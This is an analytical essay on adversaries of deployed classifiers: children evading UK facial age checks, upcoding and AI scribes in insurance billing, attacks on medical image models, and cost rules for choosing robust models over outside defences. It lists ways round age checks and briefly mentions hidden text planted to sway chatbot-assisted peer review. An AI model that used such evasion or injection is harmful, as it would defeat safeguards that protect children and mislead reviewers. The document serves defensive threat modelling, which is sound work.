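In November 2026, the face-recognition company CaraComp told parents in a blog post, *How to Bypass Age Verification* (2026), that about a third of UK teenagers had got past age checks. It took the figure of 32 per cent from a trade news report about a survey by a charity, the Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability* (2026). The survey covered nearly 10,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, so it does not describe the whole UK. By CaraComp's account, the most common methods were using a VPN and finding sites that never asked for proof of age, neither of which involves fooling a face check.

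An earlier survey, Internet Matters' *Are children safer online?*, also found that 32 per cent of children had bypassed age checks, with methods that included "drawing on facial hair". According to Farrant (2026), in *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*, the survey sampled 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents and covered the previous two months.

The widely reported drawn moustaches came from families in focus groups, not from the survey. According to the Age Verification Providers Association, the most common method in the survey was entering a false date of birth, which 13 per cent of children reported. Another 9 per cent had used someone else's login and 8 per cent someone else's device. The association says 7 per cent of all children had used a VPN to get past a check, but Ofcom reads the figure as 7 per cent of those who had bypassed one,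 or about 2 per cent of all children.

Ofcom's own surveys asked narrower questions and found much lower rates.

| Survey | Children surveyed | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | UK, aged 9 to 16 | Any bypass in the past two months, including a false birth date | 32% |
| Youth Endowment Fund, as CaraComp reports it | England and Wales, aged 13 to 17 | Any bypass, including finding sites with no check | 32% |
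| Ofcom, media use | UK, aged 13 to 17 | Getting around stronger checks, such as face scans or photo ID, in the past 12 months | 5% |
| Ofcom, VPNs | Great Britain, aged 11 to 17 | Using a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people in the past six months | 5% |

The difference between 32 and 5 per cent therefore depends largely on what counts as an age check. None of these figures is a failure rate for facial age estimation, which would have to be a share of the children who attempted it. Ofcom also warns that children may not want to admit to getting around a check, so 5 per cent could be too low.

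Ofcom avoided this problem in another study by monitoring the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight per cent visited a pornography service, and half of those visited only services with age checks. Eighty-seven per cent of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met a check. Five children who visited pornography services had also taken part in an earlier round. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after it introduced age checks, but one boy who had previously used only Pornhub went on to visit 25 different services. Nearly half the services that children in the study visited had no check.

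Dating apps indicate more directly what happens without a safety margin. The four dating services in Ofcom's sample relied mainly on facial age estimation. None used a challenge age when Ofcom asked, and two had no liveness detection. In December 2025, 12 per cent of 15- to 17-year-olds in an audience panel visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new duties began. These visitors spent an average of one to four hours there that month, depending on the app, so some had probably got in. But the December figure comes from only 118 teenagers, and the panel does not show how any of them gained access. The services later identified fewer than 0.04 per cent of checked users as under 18, which could mean that few children passed or that the services rarely caught those who did. After discussions with Ofcom, the services began adding challenge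 ages and liveness detection.

### What each group wants

Not all children want to defeat the checks. The Youth Endowment Fund found that teenagers support age restrictions, although those closest to violence say they would get around them. Parents are divided too. In the Internet Matters survey, 26 per cent had allowed their child to bypass a check, and 17 per cent had helped. A parent may reasonably judge that a mature 15-year-old can use a particular app, but the check has still failed for the platform and the regulator.

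Platforms want to satisfy the law without losing adult customers. The checks cost a median of about £0.06 each in Ofcom's sample, but estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Some visitors moved to sites without checks, one of which grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to around 25,000. A pornography site that adopts a threshold of 25 loses every 22-year-old who gives up, while much of the benefit goes to children and their families. It therefore has a commercial incentive to set a lower threshold than the regulator would want.

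Penalties can change that incentive. By July 2026, Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 per cent of those services had introduced checks or blocked UK users. It had fined seven providers, and the largest fine was £1.35 million. Ofcom concludes that properly designed checks work on individual pornography sites but not yet across the sector, because users can go elsewhere.

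Some adults avoid the checks even though a correct age estimate would let them in. Among current users of online pornography who had declined to prove their age, 96 per cent gave a reason connected with personal data, as did 96 per cent of those who had ways around the checks. These adults do not gain from a classifier's error, but they add to the demand for VPNs and unchecked sites that children can also use.

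### Stronger checks and more data

Supporters of facial age estimation argue that it needs less personal information than checking an identity document. Two social media services told Ofcom that they analyse the face on the user's device and receive little more than a pass or fail. However, one pornography service's supplier keeps facial images for up to an hour, and another social media service generally stores data for 72 hours.

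The safety margin weakens this argument, because people who fall below the threshold may have to show identity documents. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 18 to 25 sends 63 more of every 100 people aged 22 to a second check. That check can pose a greater privacy risk than the face scan. In 2025, a breach at a company that handled customer service for Discord may have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photographs, which the company had used to review appeals about age.

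Opponents also object to how much data is collected. Greene calls the process in Meta's settlement "rights-threatening" and says the settlement requires Meta to gather and keep more information about teenagers, when it should have reduced the company's surveillance. Huddleston (2026), in *Online Age Verification Has Guaranteed Costs and Uncertain Benefits*, urges policymakers to weigh the costs of age-check laws as well as their possible benefits. CaraComp mentions 438 security researchers who asked governments to pause age-based controls, citing VPNs, borrowed logins and a black market in verified accounts.

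The evidence on benefits is mixed. In Ofcom's surveys, 70 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in a four-week period before the UK duties took effect, and 73 per cent afterwards. The Youth Endowment Fund found that the share of teenagers who had seen violent content on social media fell from 70 per cent in 2025 to 61 per cent in 2026. Neither comparison isolates the effect of age checks, because platforms also changed how they moderate and recommend content. The fall in visits to Pornhub is more closely connected to a check, but the data come from only five children.

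Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, say that services must meet both their safety and privacy duties. Some security improvements are easy to reconcile with both. Limiting attempts requires only a short-lived count, and liveness detection can work on a video that the service then deletes. Others need more data. The Age Verification Providers Association recommends monitoring users' behaviour for signs that a child is using an adult's account, and examining VPN traffic for signs that a user is a child in the UK. It also recommends repeating the age check periodically, which would catch some borrowed accounts but require adults who had already passed to show their faces again.

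## How to tell which systems will acquire adversaries

Facial age estimation gained adversaries although the software's task barely changed. The other deployed classifiers also gained adversaries because of events outside the model, which are listed in the last column of the table. In the peer review row, the adversary is an author and the system is a chatbot that a reviewer consults.

| System | Owner | Input supplier | What an error is worth, and to whom | Feedback to the adversary | Cheapest likely attack | What created the adversary |
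|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing filters | Mail provider or platform | Anyone who can send a message or publish a page | Very little per message to a spammer, much more per victim to a phisher | Late, and mixed with other decisions | Reword the message or crop the logo | Filters began to block messages that earned money |
| Gmail's file-type classifier | Google | Anyone who emails an attachment | Malware may avoid the right scanner, to its sender's benefit | Whether a test file arrives | Possibly a polyglot, but nobody has compared costs | Google used file types to choose malware scanners |
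| Résumé screening | Employer | Applicants | An interview, to the applicant | Almost none | Hidden keywords | Employers let software rank applications |
| AI-assisted peer review | Reviewer who consults a chatbot | Authors | A better score, to the author | Only the finished review | A hidden sentence, or a visible rewrite for $0.25 | Reviewers gave papers to language models |
| Facial age checks | Website or app | Children and adults | Access, to the child | An immediate pass or fail | A site with no check, or an adult's login | Laws made access depend on age |

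A system can acquire adversaries even if it doesn't give them good feedback. Examples include applicants and authors who hide text. Invisibility mainly hinders attacks that need many attempts, so an owner can't assume an invisible system has no adversaries.

An accuracy test would have missed every event in the last column. These events changed who wanted an error, or what a person could do to cause one, without making any model worse at handling the inputs it already received.

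### How a harmless use becomes contested

Suppose that an attempt to cause an error succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth v to the person who tries. The attempt costs c in money and effort, and with probability d it leads to a penalty of L. Someone who cares only about these quantities will try when

s × v > c + d × L

In many uses of a classifier, v is zero for everyone who supplies inputs. A programmer, for example, gains nothing when a text editor shows a file in the wrong colours. But v does not have to be large to attract adversaries. If the prize is $50, an attempt that works once in 100 times is worth making as long as the attempt costs less than 50 cents and carries no penalty. The owner also has to consider the most tempted suppliers rather than the average one.

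The most familiar way to create adversaries is to tie the output to money or rank, which raises v. A list of skills on a résumé became valuable when employers used it to decide whom to interview. This can happen without any new software. For example, a manager might start awarding bonuses based on a score that its developers intended as background information.

A component can also acquire adversaries when it becomes part of a security system, as Magika did when Gmail used it to choose scanners. Its adversaries then include those of whatever it protects. The developers may not know this has happened, because anyone can download an open-source classifier and put it in front of a malware scanner. Whoever makes that change has to redo the threat analysis, since the classifier's published test results apply to its earlier use.

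A law that attaches a consequence to a classifier's output can create millions of adversaries at once, most of whom have never tried to deceive a computer system. It also gives the most warning, because governments usually announce when it will take effect. From about spring 2027, social media companies in the UK can expect many children under 16 to want a higher age estimate.

When a new kind of model reads the input, s rises instead of v. For example, hidden text in a paper could influence a review only once reviewers began to use language models. This change is hard for an organisation to notice, because its list of approved AI systems would not include a chatbot that reviewers use on their own.

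These changes can make a sensible decision to ignore evasion outdated. Grosse and colleagues' slides for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* list three reasons practitioners gave for considering evasion irrelevant: they controlled access to their data, evasion did not apply to their use, or they doubted that an attacker existed. Each reason may be correct at first. But access control does not help an employer who has to accept résumés from anyone, and doubts that an attacker exists can become outdated the day a law takes effect.

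### A procedure that starts with people

The cases suggest five steps for an owner to follow before deployment and repeat when circumstances change.

1. List everyone who supplies inputs and everyone who gains from an error. Consider false positives and false negatives separately, and include customers, staff and the owner.
2. Write down what each of these people wants without mentioning the model.
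3. Find the cheapest way for each of them to get it. Start with ways around the model, then repeated attempts with unaltered inputs, then crude changes, and only then technical attacks. Count time, skill and risk as well as money.
4. Record what each person can observe, including how soon they learn the result and how many times they can try.
5. Name the events that should reopen the analysis, and make someone responsible for watching for them.

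The second step keeps the owner from settling on one attack too early. If the adversary's goal is stated as making Magika mislabel a file, the owner will naturally study gradients. If it is stated as running a program on the recipient's computer, the owner will also think of polyglots, links to a download site and stolen passwords. Likewise, fooling an age estimator is only one way for a child to watch a video.

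Published measures of attack difficulty are a poor substitute for the third step. Security researchers use different norms to measure the size of a change in different kinds of data, and Vorobeychik suspects these choices reflect each field's habits more than any analysis of threats.

If the owner finds nobody in the first step who gains from an error, they can skip to the fifth. People may still fool the classifier for fun, as they did with *Not Hotdog*, but its owner had little to lose.

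### A worked example: hospital insurance claims

An imaginary American health insurer uses a model to sort hospital claims into those it pays at once and those a person reviews. Insurers mostly pay for hospital stays by diagnosis-related group, a category of admission with its own payment level. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 independent health insurers, explains in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that secondary diagnoses can move a patient into a higher-paying tier.

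Hospitals supply the claims, but doctors, billing staff and software vendors influence what goes into them. When the model passes an unjustified claim, the hospital gains, and so may a vendor that sells its product as a way to increase revenue. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* reports that Ambience Healthcare, which makes software that drafts medical notes, advertised in July 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". When the model holds back a valid claim, the insurer, which owns the model, gains at least until the hospital appeals. The list of people who benefit from errors should therefore include the owner, and someone else should help to measure those errors.

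The people and organizations that submit claims to a health insurer have different goals. A hospital wants full payment for the care it gave, a criminal wants payment for care that nobody gave, and a doctor may want the insurer to cover one patient's treatment. Their claims may be similar, but only the criminal's goal requires a false claim.

The easiest way for a hospital to raise its payment is to record more diagnoses. For example, a busy doctor would once have left a surgical patient's mild anaemia out of the notes, but recording it is truthful and may raise the payment. A hospital can also leave out a diagnosis. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse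 the combination. The society recommended billing instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Exaggerating diagnoses or inventing treatments is riskier, but even that requires no knowledge of the model.

The possible gains are large enough to matter. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a health system whose revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per clinician per month after it adopted AI note-taking software. For 500 clinicians, that would be about $6 million a year. The study behind this figure is hosted by a vendor of such software, so the health system may be an unusually successful customer.

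Hospitals get far better feedback than job applicants because they eventually receive a decision on every claim. *Denials Management*, from the healthcare finance association HFMA, reports that insurers initially refused 11.65 per cent of claims in the first eleven months of 2025. At that rate, a hospital that sends 10,000 claims would have about 1,165 refusals to learn from, and a vendor that serves many hospitals could learn from many more.

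The insurer's risk depends on how it uses the output. If the model only sets the order in which staff read claims, an error mostly causes a delay. The insurer should repeat the analysis if it starts letting the model reduce payments automatically, requiring scans or notes as proof, or using a language model to read those notes. It should also do so after relevant changes outside the company, such as a new law on automated decisions or the spread of documentation software among hospitals. The insurer should also investigate any diagnosis that becomes much more common while its usual treatment does not.

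### Where published guidance starts

Several guides can help teams find possible attacks. NIST's terminology guide, AI 100-2 (2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also covers the limits of known defences. ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the non-profit MITRE, divides attacks into successive tactics, such as gathering information and gaining access to a model, and illustrates them with case studies. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI lists questions for engineers, such as whether they train on data from users and how they would detect tampering with that data.

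All three are mainly organised around attacks on AI systems, so a team could work through them without asking who would benefit from an error. A teenager who gets an older brother to take the age check and a hospital that writes fuller notes don't look much like entries in a catalogue of attacks. A catalogue also lists many attacks that nobody has a reason to try on a particular system. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) argued that benchmarks were not enough and called for a framework to rank threats realistically.

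Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, suggest asking what a published attack requires, whether meeting those requirements would reveal a larger security problem (such as a data leak), and whether ordinary security measures already deal with that problem.

Eykholt and colleagues apply these questions to an attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records improperly. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, hides one improper request among innocent-looking ones. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detection model, but they expect only the hospital's IT staff to have that knowledge, and an IT insider could bypass the detector entirely. In a version that assumes less knowledge, the attacker still knows about 30 per cent of the week's access log, or roughly 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would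 know of only 140 requests from their own work.

A catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS is most useful after the owner has identified who might attack the system and why. The owner can then use it to find routes they overlooked, and its sequence of tactics to see where they could interrupt an attack. Eykholt and colleagues point out that evasion comes midway through an attack, after the adversary has had to study the system, often in ways a defender could notice.

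### A forecast about medicine

The procedure is only worth following if people can foresee adversaries. Finlayson and colleagues predicted in 2018 and 2019 that billing would create adversaries for medical classifiers, so their prediction offers a test.

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 that existing behaviour in American healthcare showed that the incentives to attack medical models might already be in place, though they acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack on one. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and doctors and hospitals wanted insurers to pay more while insurers wanted to pay less. Providers already practised upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed, and insurers were responding with automated fraud detection.

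Before paying for a mole's removal, an insurer might require a classifier to confirm that the mole looks cancerous. Dishonest doctors would first send pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked that each picture came from the right patient, the doctors would start making invisible changes to genuine pictures. Small perturbations have a purpose here that they lack in most examples, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images can identify a patient, and a tiny change leaves the identifying details intact.

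Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading medical systems to show that the last stage was feasible (*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, 2018). One looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and one for melanoma in pictures of skin. The researchers attacked each classifier with tiny changes to every pixel and with a visible patch that they could add to any image. In the limited-knowledge tests, they designed the attack on a separately trained model with the same architecture. The table shows the share of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

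| Images | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Tiny changes, full knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny changes, limited knowledge | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, full knowledge | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Visible patch, limited knowledge | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The patch made from a real image was a control, and its weaker effect shows that the attacks did more than cover part of the picture. The experiment shows that such classifiers were fragile, but almost any image classifier of the time would have failed in the same way, so the prediction that someone would exploit the weakness depends on the argument about money.

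Finlayson and colleagues did not think regulators should keep vulnerable models out of medicine, since those models might help millions of patients. They also saw a case for waiting to regulate, because early rules could commit the industry to the wrong threat model. As a modest first step, they suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when a machine captures it, so that investigators could detect later changes. The fingerprint would not reveal a patch stuck to the camera lens, a possibility raised in the 2018 paper, and it would do nothing about misleading billing codes.

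### What hospitals and insurers did next

Software has since become important on both sides of the billing dispute, but it mostly processes text and codes rather than images. Many hospitals use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and tools that search records for conditions to bill. Insurers use AI to review the resulting claims.

Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's estimate that more intensive billing for hospital stays cost its member companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 per cent and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025. The member companies cover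 more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $10 per person over two years. The association's earlier estimate, in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, covered the whole country and included outpatient care. It put spending that "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion.

The association mainly argues that treatment did not increase along with the diagnoses. For example, more bowel surgery patients had a diagnosis of anaemia, but blood transfusions did not become more common. This is good evidence that the patients had not become much sicker. It does not show that the diagnoses were false, because mild anaemia is a real condition that often needs no transfusion. A change in billing codes also does not show which hospitals used AI, or whether AI caused the change.

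Hospitals and software companies give other explanations. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the $942 million estimate, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population, changes in coding rules and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. A standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. That gradual rise alone would not explain a 55 per cent increase in one diagnosis, though new coding rules might. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that vendors say their tools correct years of incomplete records.

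If the vendors are right, many of the extra payments involve no classification error, because the conditions are real and the insurer's model is correct to accept them. The problem is then the payment scale, which was set when doctors left many minor conditions out of their notes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which held a workshop for both sides in January 2026, warns that AI-assisted coding would raise costs even if every code were accurate. Participants generally supported adjusting prices in response. A better fraud detector would not help with accurate claims, so an owner needs to know whether the people on its list want the classifier to make errors or only to give correct outputs that cost the owner money.

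Some insurers have responded by downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the hospital billed. The American Hospital Association objects that insurers often do this automatically, without looking at medical records. The Peterson Health Technology Institute says across-the-board cuts may hurt providers that never adopted AI, which tend to be smaller and more rural. They would lose income because insurers were defending against other providers' behaviour, much as a stricter résumé filter can hurt honest applicants. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

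AI has also affected prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve treatment in advance. Workshop participants described "bot wars", in which software on each side keeps sending messages to the other. One round costs an insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30. If automation halved those costs but tripled the number of rounds, the total cost would rise by half. Each side still expects to benefit. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the insurer UnitedHealth projects savings of nearly $1 billion from AI in 2026, while the hospital company HCA expects about $400 million.

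The 2018 paper correctly forecast who would compete and why. It suggested that providers could choose codes or words that were "individually truthful" but together brought unusually high payments, which is close to what insurers now allege. Its forecast of technique was much less accurate. Most of its experiments tested invisible changes to scans, but the current dispute concerns notes and codes. Finlayson and colleagues also expected that insurers might secretly alter images to avoid paying for surgery, but hospitals now accuse insurers of openly using software to cut payments.

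This is one case, and the prediction was easier because upcoding was already common. It was a prediction that people in an existing conflict would adopt new tools. The altered stop sign, by contrast, began as a technique with no known attacker. An owner can probably predict who will attack and why better than how, so a defence against one predicted method is riskier than a system that can respond to several.

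### When the owner is in the wrong

Threat modellers normally take the owner's side, but the people they call adversaries may have the better cause. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) make this argument about facial recognition in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The software cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so a defence that identifies masked robbers will also identify masked protesters. Albert and colleagues criticise people who call for machine learning to be made impossible to deceive but never specify who would be deceiving it.

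Albert and colleagues describe three kinds of attack with legitimate uses. People could test whether a company had trained a face recognition model on their photographs, which might help them sue. Photographers could alter pictures of a demonstration so that software would not recognise the people in them. EqualAIs, a project that makes faces harder for software to detect, was an early tool of this kind. Applicants for credit might need to extract information from a lender's secret model to find out whether it discriminates by race or gender. Securing a model against these attacks would protect its owner from scrutiny as well as from criminals.

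Tools for resisting a classifier are vulnerable because its owner can respond after users have acted. A photographer who posts an altered picture cannot change the copies that others have saved, but the police can analyse those copies with next year's software. A tool that works today may therefore give protesters false confidence.

Resistance can also lead to more intrusive surveillance. Albert and colleagues imagine a government that responds to masks with software that recognises partly covered faces. Protesters turn to specially patterned clothing and glasses, and the government starts identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. The researchers admit that the example may seem far-fetched, but its first steps are plausible and each side's response makes sense on its own.

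Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors investigate how customers will use a system, refuse to serve governments with poor human rights records, and not help clients strengthen systems against people such as peaceful protesters. They also suggest that products record how people use and attack them. Such a log could backfire, because a record of attempts to avoid recognition would be valuable to the government the protesters fear. They model their proposals on the commercial spyware industry, where they concede that voluntary rules have done little to stop abuses by buyers.

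Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller but expects the insurer's risk model to refuse it. The doctor could add phrases to the record that would secure approval. This would evade the model, but it might also correct the model's mistake. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public insurance programme for older people, patients and doctors appeal only 12 per cent of refused authorisations, but 82 per cent of those appeals succeed. The cases that people choose to appeal are probably stronger than the rest, so the figure does not show that most refusals are wrong. Some are, though, so an insurer that makes its model harder to influence without making appeals easier will also prevent some of its own errors from being corrected.

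## When to build a more robust model and when to change the system around it

Once the owner of a classifier knows who would attack it, they still have to decide how much to spend on stopping them. The owner can use a robust model, trained to keep its answers when someone alters the input in particular ways. Or they can keep the ordinary model and change what happens before or after it, for example by delaying a payment until someone has checked it. Robust models usually cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the owner needs a way to compare the options.

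### From the attacker's costs to the owner's budget

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that the owner first weigh what an adversary would gain from an attack against what it would cost them, to estimate how likely the attack is. The owner then combines that likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do to get the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a defence, including development, computing power and upkeep. The researchers add that severe damage in a what-if analysis does not justify spending money to defend against an attack that nobody is likely to attempt.

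Suppose a successful attack would cost the owner $500,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year. The expected loss is $5,000, so a $50,000 defence would cost more than it saves even if it worked perfectly. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000, and the same defence saves more than it costs if it prevents more than half of the attacks.

Real owners rarely have such exact figures. Apruzzese and colleagues rate each quantity only as high or low, and their answer is "maybe" for two of the four combinations of risk and defence cost. They suggest using the time it takes to write the code as an imperfect estimate of human effort.

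### A break-even rule for robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a more precise rule for choosing between an ordinary model and a robust one. It uses five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model.
- p is the attack rate, the share of all inputs that come from adversaries.
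- cn is the cost of an error on an ordinary input.
- ca is the cost of an error on an adversary's input.

The rule assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes the same share of errors on all inputs, whoever supplied them. The average cost per input is then

ordinary model: cn·(1 − p)·(1 − A) + ca·p

robust model: cn·(1 − p)·(1 − A + z) + ca·p·(1 − A + z)

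Switching to the robust model saves ca·p·(A − z) on attacks and loses cn·(1 − p)·z on ordinary inputs. The two amounts are equal when

z = ca·p·A / (cn·(1 − p) + ca·p)

The table gives the largest accuracy loss, in percentage points, at which a robust model is still worth having if the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate.

| Attack rate | Both errors cost the same | Adversarial error costs 10 times as much | Adversarial error costs 100 times as much |
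|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50 | 87 |

When both errors cost the same, the formula reduces to z = p·A. With a 1 per cent attack rate, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate, which leaves very little room for lost accuracy. If an adversarial error costs 100 times as much, the owner could accept a model that is right only about half the time. An owner who is unsure of the cost ratio therefore cannot get a useful answer by measuring accuracy more carefully.

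Robust training also costs money. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, estimate that it multiplies training time by roughly the number of steps in the simulated attack, because each step requires another full pass through the network. Raff and colleagues put the increase in computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times in some cases. If D is the extra cost divided by the number of decisions the model will make, the break-even point becomes

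ca·p·(A − z) − cn·(1 − p)·z = D

and when both errors cost the same amount c,

c = D / (p·A − z)

Raff and colleagues' full equation has a minus sign that should be a plus, but their result for equal costs agrees with this one. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million, the model makes 100 million decisions, the attack rate is 1 per cent and the accuracy loss is half a point. D is then one cent, and the robust model saves money if an error costs more than about $2.22. With only a million decisions, an error would have to cost more than $222. If the accuracy loss reached 0.95 points, the robust model would not save money at any error cost.

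### The 7.1 per cent result

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from 2018, a graph from Kannan and colleagues' work that shows the expected accuracy of three image classifiers at every attack rate from zero to 100 per cent. One classifier had no defence, another used a version of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, and the third added logit pairing, which encourages a model to give similar scores to an image and its altered copy.

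The undefended classifier did best at low attack rates, and logit pairing did best once attacks made up at least 7.1 per cent of inputs. Adversarial training alone was more accurate than logit pairing on ordinary images and more resistant to attack than the undefended model, but it was not the best choice at any attack rate, so an owner could have ruled it out without knowing the rate.

The 7.1 per cent threshold soon stopped mattering in practice. In July 2018, the same month as Gilmer and colleagues' critique, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a released model that used the method (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Kannan and colleagues had tried attacks of up to ten steps and reported that their model still labelled 27.9 per cent of the altered images correctly. With up to 1,000 steps, Engstrom and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.6 per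 cent, about the same as for an ordinary network. Kannan and colleagues replied that their results came from different models, which they had not released.

If the 0.6 per cent figure is right, logit pairing reduced accuracy on ordinary images and provided almost no protection, so no realistic attack rate would justify using it. A break-even calculation therefore depends on the strength of the attack used to test the robust model, and an owner should recalculate whenever someone publishes a stronger attack.

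### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the attack rate as fixed, but adversaries repeat attacks that work, and others copy them. An owner who measures a rate of 1 per cent and keeps the ordinary model could face 10 per cent a few months later. With equal costs, that would raise the acceptable accuracy loss from 0.95 to 9.5 points. Conversely, an owner whose defences work well will see few attacks and may decide that the defences are unnecessary. The owner therefore needs to estimate the attack rate that each option would lead to.

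Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of decisions, which puts a probable upper limit on the attack rate. If an owner checks 1,000 decisions and finds no attacks, the rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That is reassuring if adversarial and ordinary errors do equal harm, because a robust model would then be worthwhile only if it lost less than about 0.3 points of accuracy. But if an adversarial error does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, even a rate of 0.3 per cent would justify losing about 71 points, so the owner would have to check far more decisions. The checkers must also be able to recognise attacks.

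The assumption that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds favours the robust model. In one test that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks by adversaries with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time. A more general rule is that the robust model pays, ignoring training costs, when

ca·p·(s₀ − s₁) > cn·(1 − p)·z

where s₀ and s₁ are the shares of attacks that succeed against the ordinary and robust models. With an attack rate of 1 per cent, equal costs and s₀ = 0.33, the acceptable loss falls from 0.95 points to 0.28. The gap between s₀ and s₁ can also almost disappear, as it did when attacks on Magika went beyond its adversarial training. Against those attacks, the owner would have given up accuracy for nothing.

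A single figure for the cost of ordinary errors also does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, which matters if a robust spam filter makes its extra mistakes by blocking invoices.

The rule also doesn't account for who bears the losses. Suppose that one in ten people who take an age check is a child trying to pass as an adult, and that the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate. Each adult turned away costs the website $1. Each child who gets in costs the website 10 cents, but does $10 of harm to the child and their family. If the website counts only its own losses, it should accept a robust model only if that model is at most about 1 point less accurate. Counting the harm to the child and their family as well raises the limit to about 50 points. A fine can bring the website's losses closer to the total.

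### Defences outside the model

The break-even rule compares two models, but the owner can also change the system around either one. Suppose a classifier makes a million decisions a month. It is 95 per cent accurate, 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, ordinary errors cost $1 each and successful attacks cost $100. A robust model would be 5 points less accurate. A measure outside the model would cost two cents per decision and stop 98 per cent of attacks without inconveniencing honest users, which is optimistic. The table leaves out training costs.

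| Choice | Ordinary errors | Successful attacks | Outside measure | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $49,500 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,049,500 |
| Robust model | $99,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $199,000 |
| Ordinary model with the outside measure | $49,500 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $89,500 |
| Robust model with the outside measure | $99,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $121,000 |

The robust model saves $850,500 a month on its own, but it adds only $31,500 to the monthly saving once the outside measure is in place, because so few attacks remain for it to stop. With these figures, the robust model stops being worthwhile when the outside measure catches more than 94.5 per cent of attacks. An owner should therefore consider outside measures first and apply the break-even rule to the attacks that would still get through.

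Most outside measures make an attack more expensive, less informative or less damaging. They also have costs, many of which fall on honest users.

| Measure | How it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Gives the owner time to notice a pattern before acting | Honest users wait too |
| Human review | Catches inputs that look wrong to a person | Staff are expensive and make mistakes |
| Identity checks | Make each attempt costlier and easier to trace | They collect personal data and exclude some people |
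| Limits on queries | Prevent long searches by trial and error | Honest users who fail may need another try |
| Reversible decisions | Reduce the loss from a successful attack | Some harm cannot be undone |
| Hidden feedback | Stops adversaries learning which change worked | Honest users cannot tell what went wrong |

Unlike the other changes, making decisions reversible can help even if every attack succeeds. Raff and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may order them to, but a criminal may have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. If holding the money for a time reduces the cost of a fraudulent loan from 100 times that of an ordinary error to 10 times, the acceptable accuracy loss at a 1 per cent attack rate falls from 48 points to 8.7.

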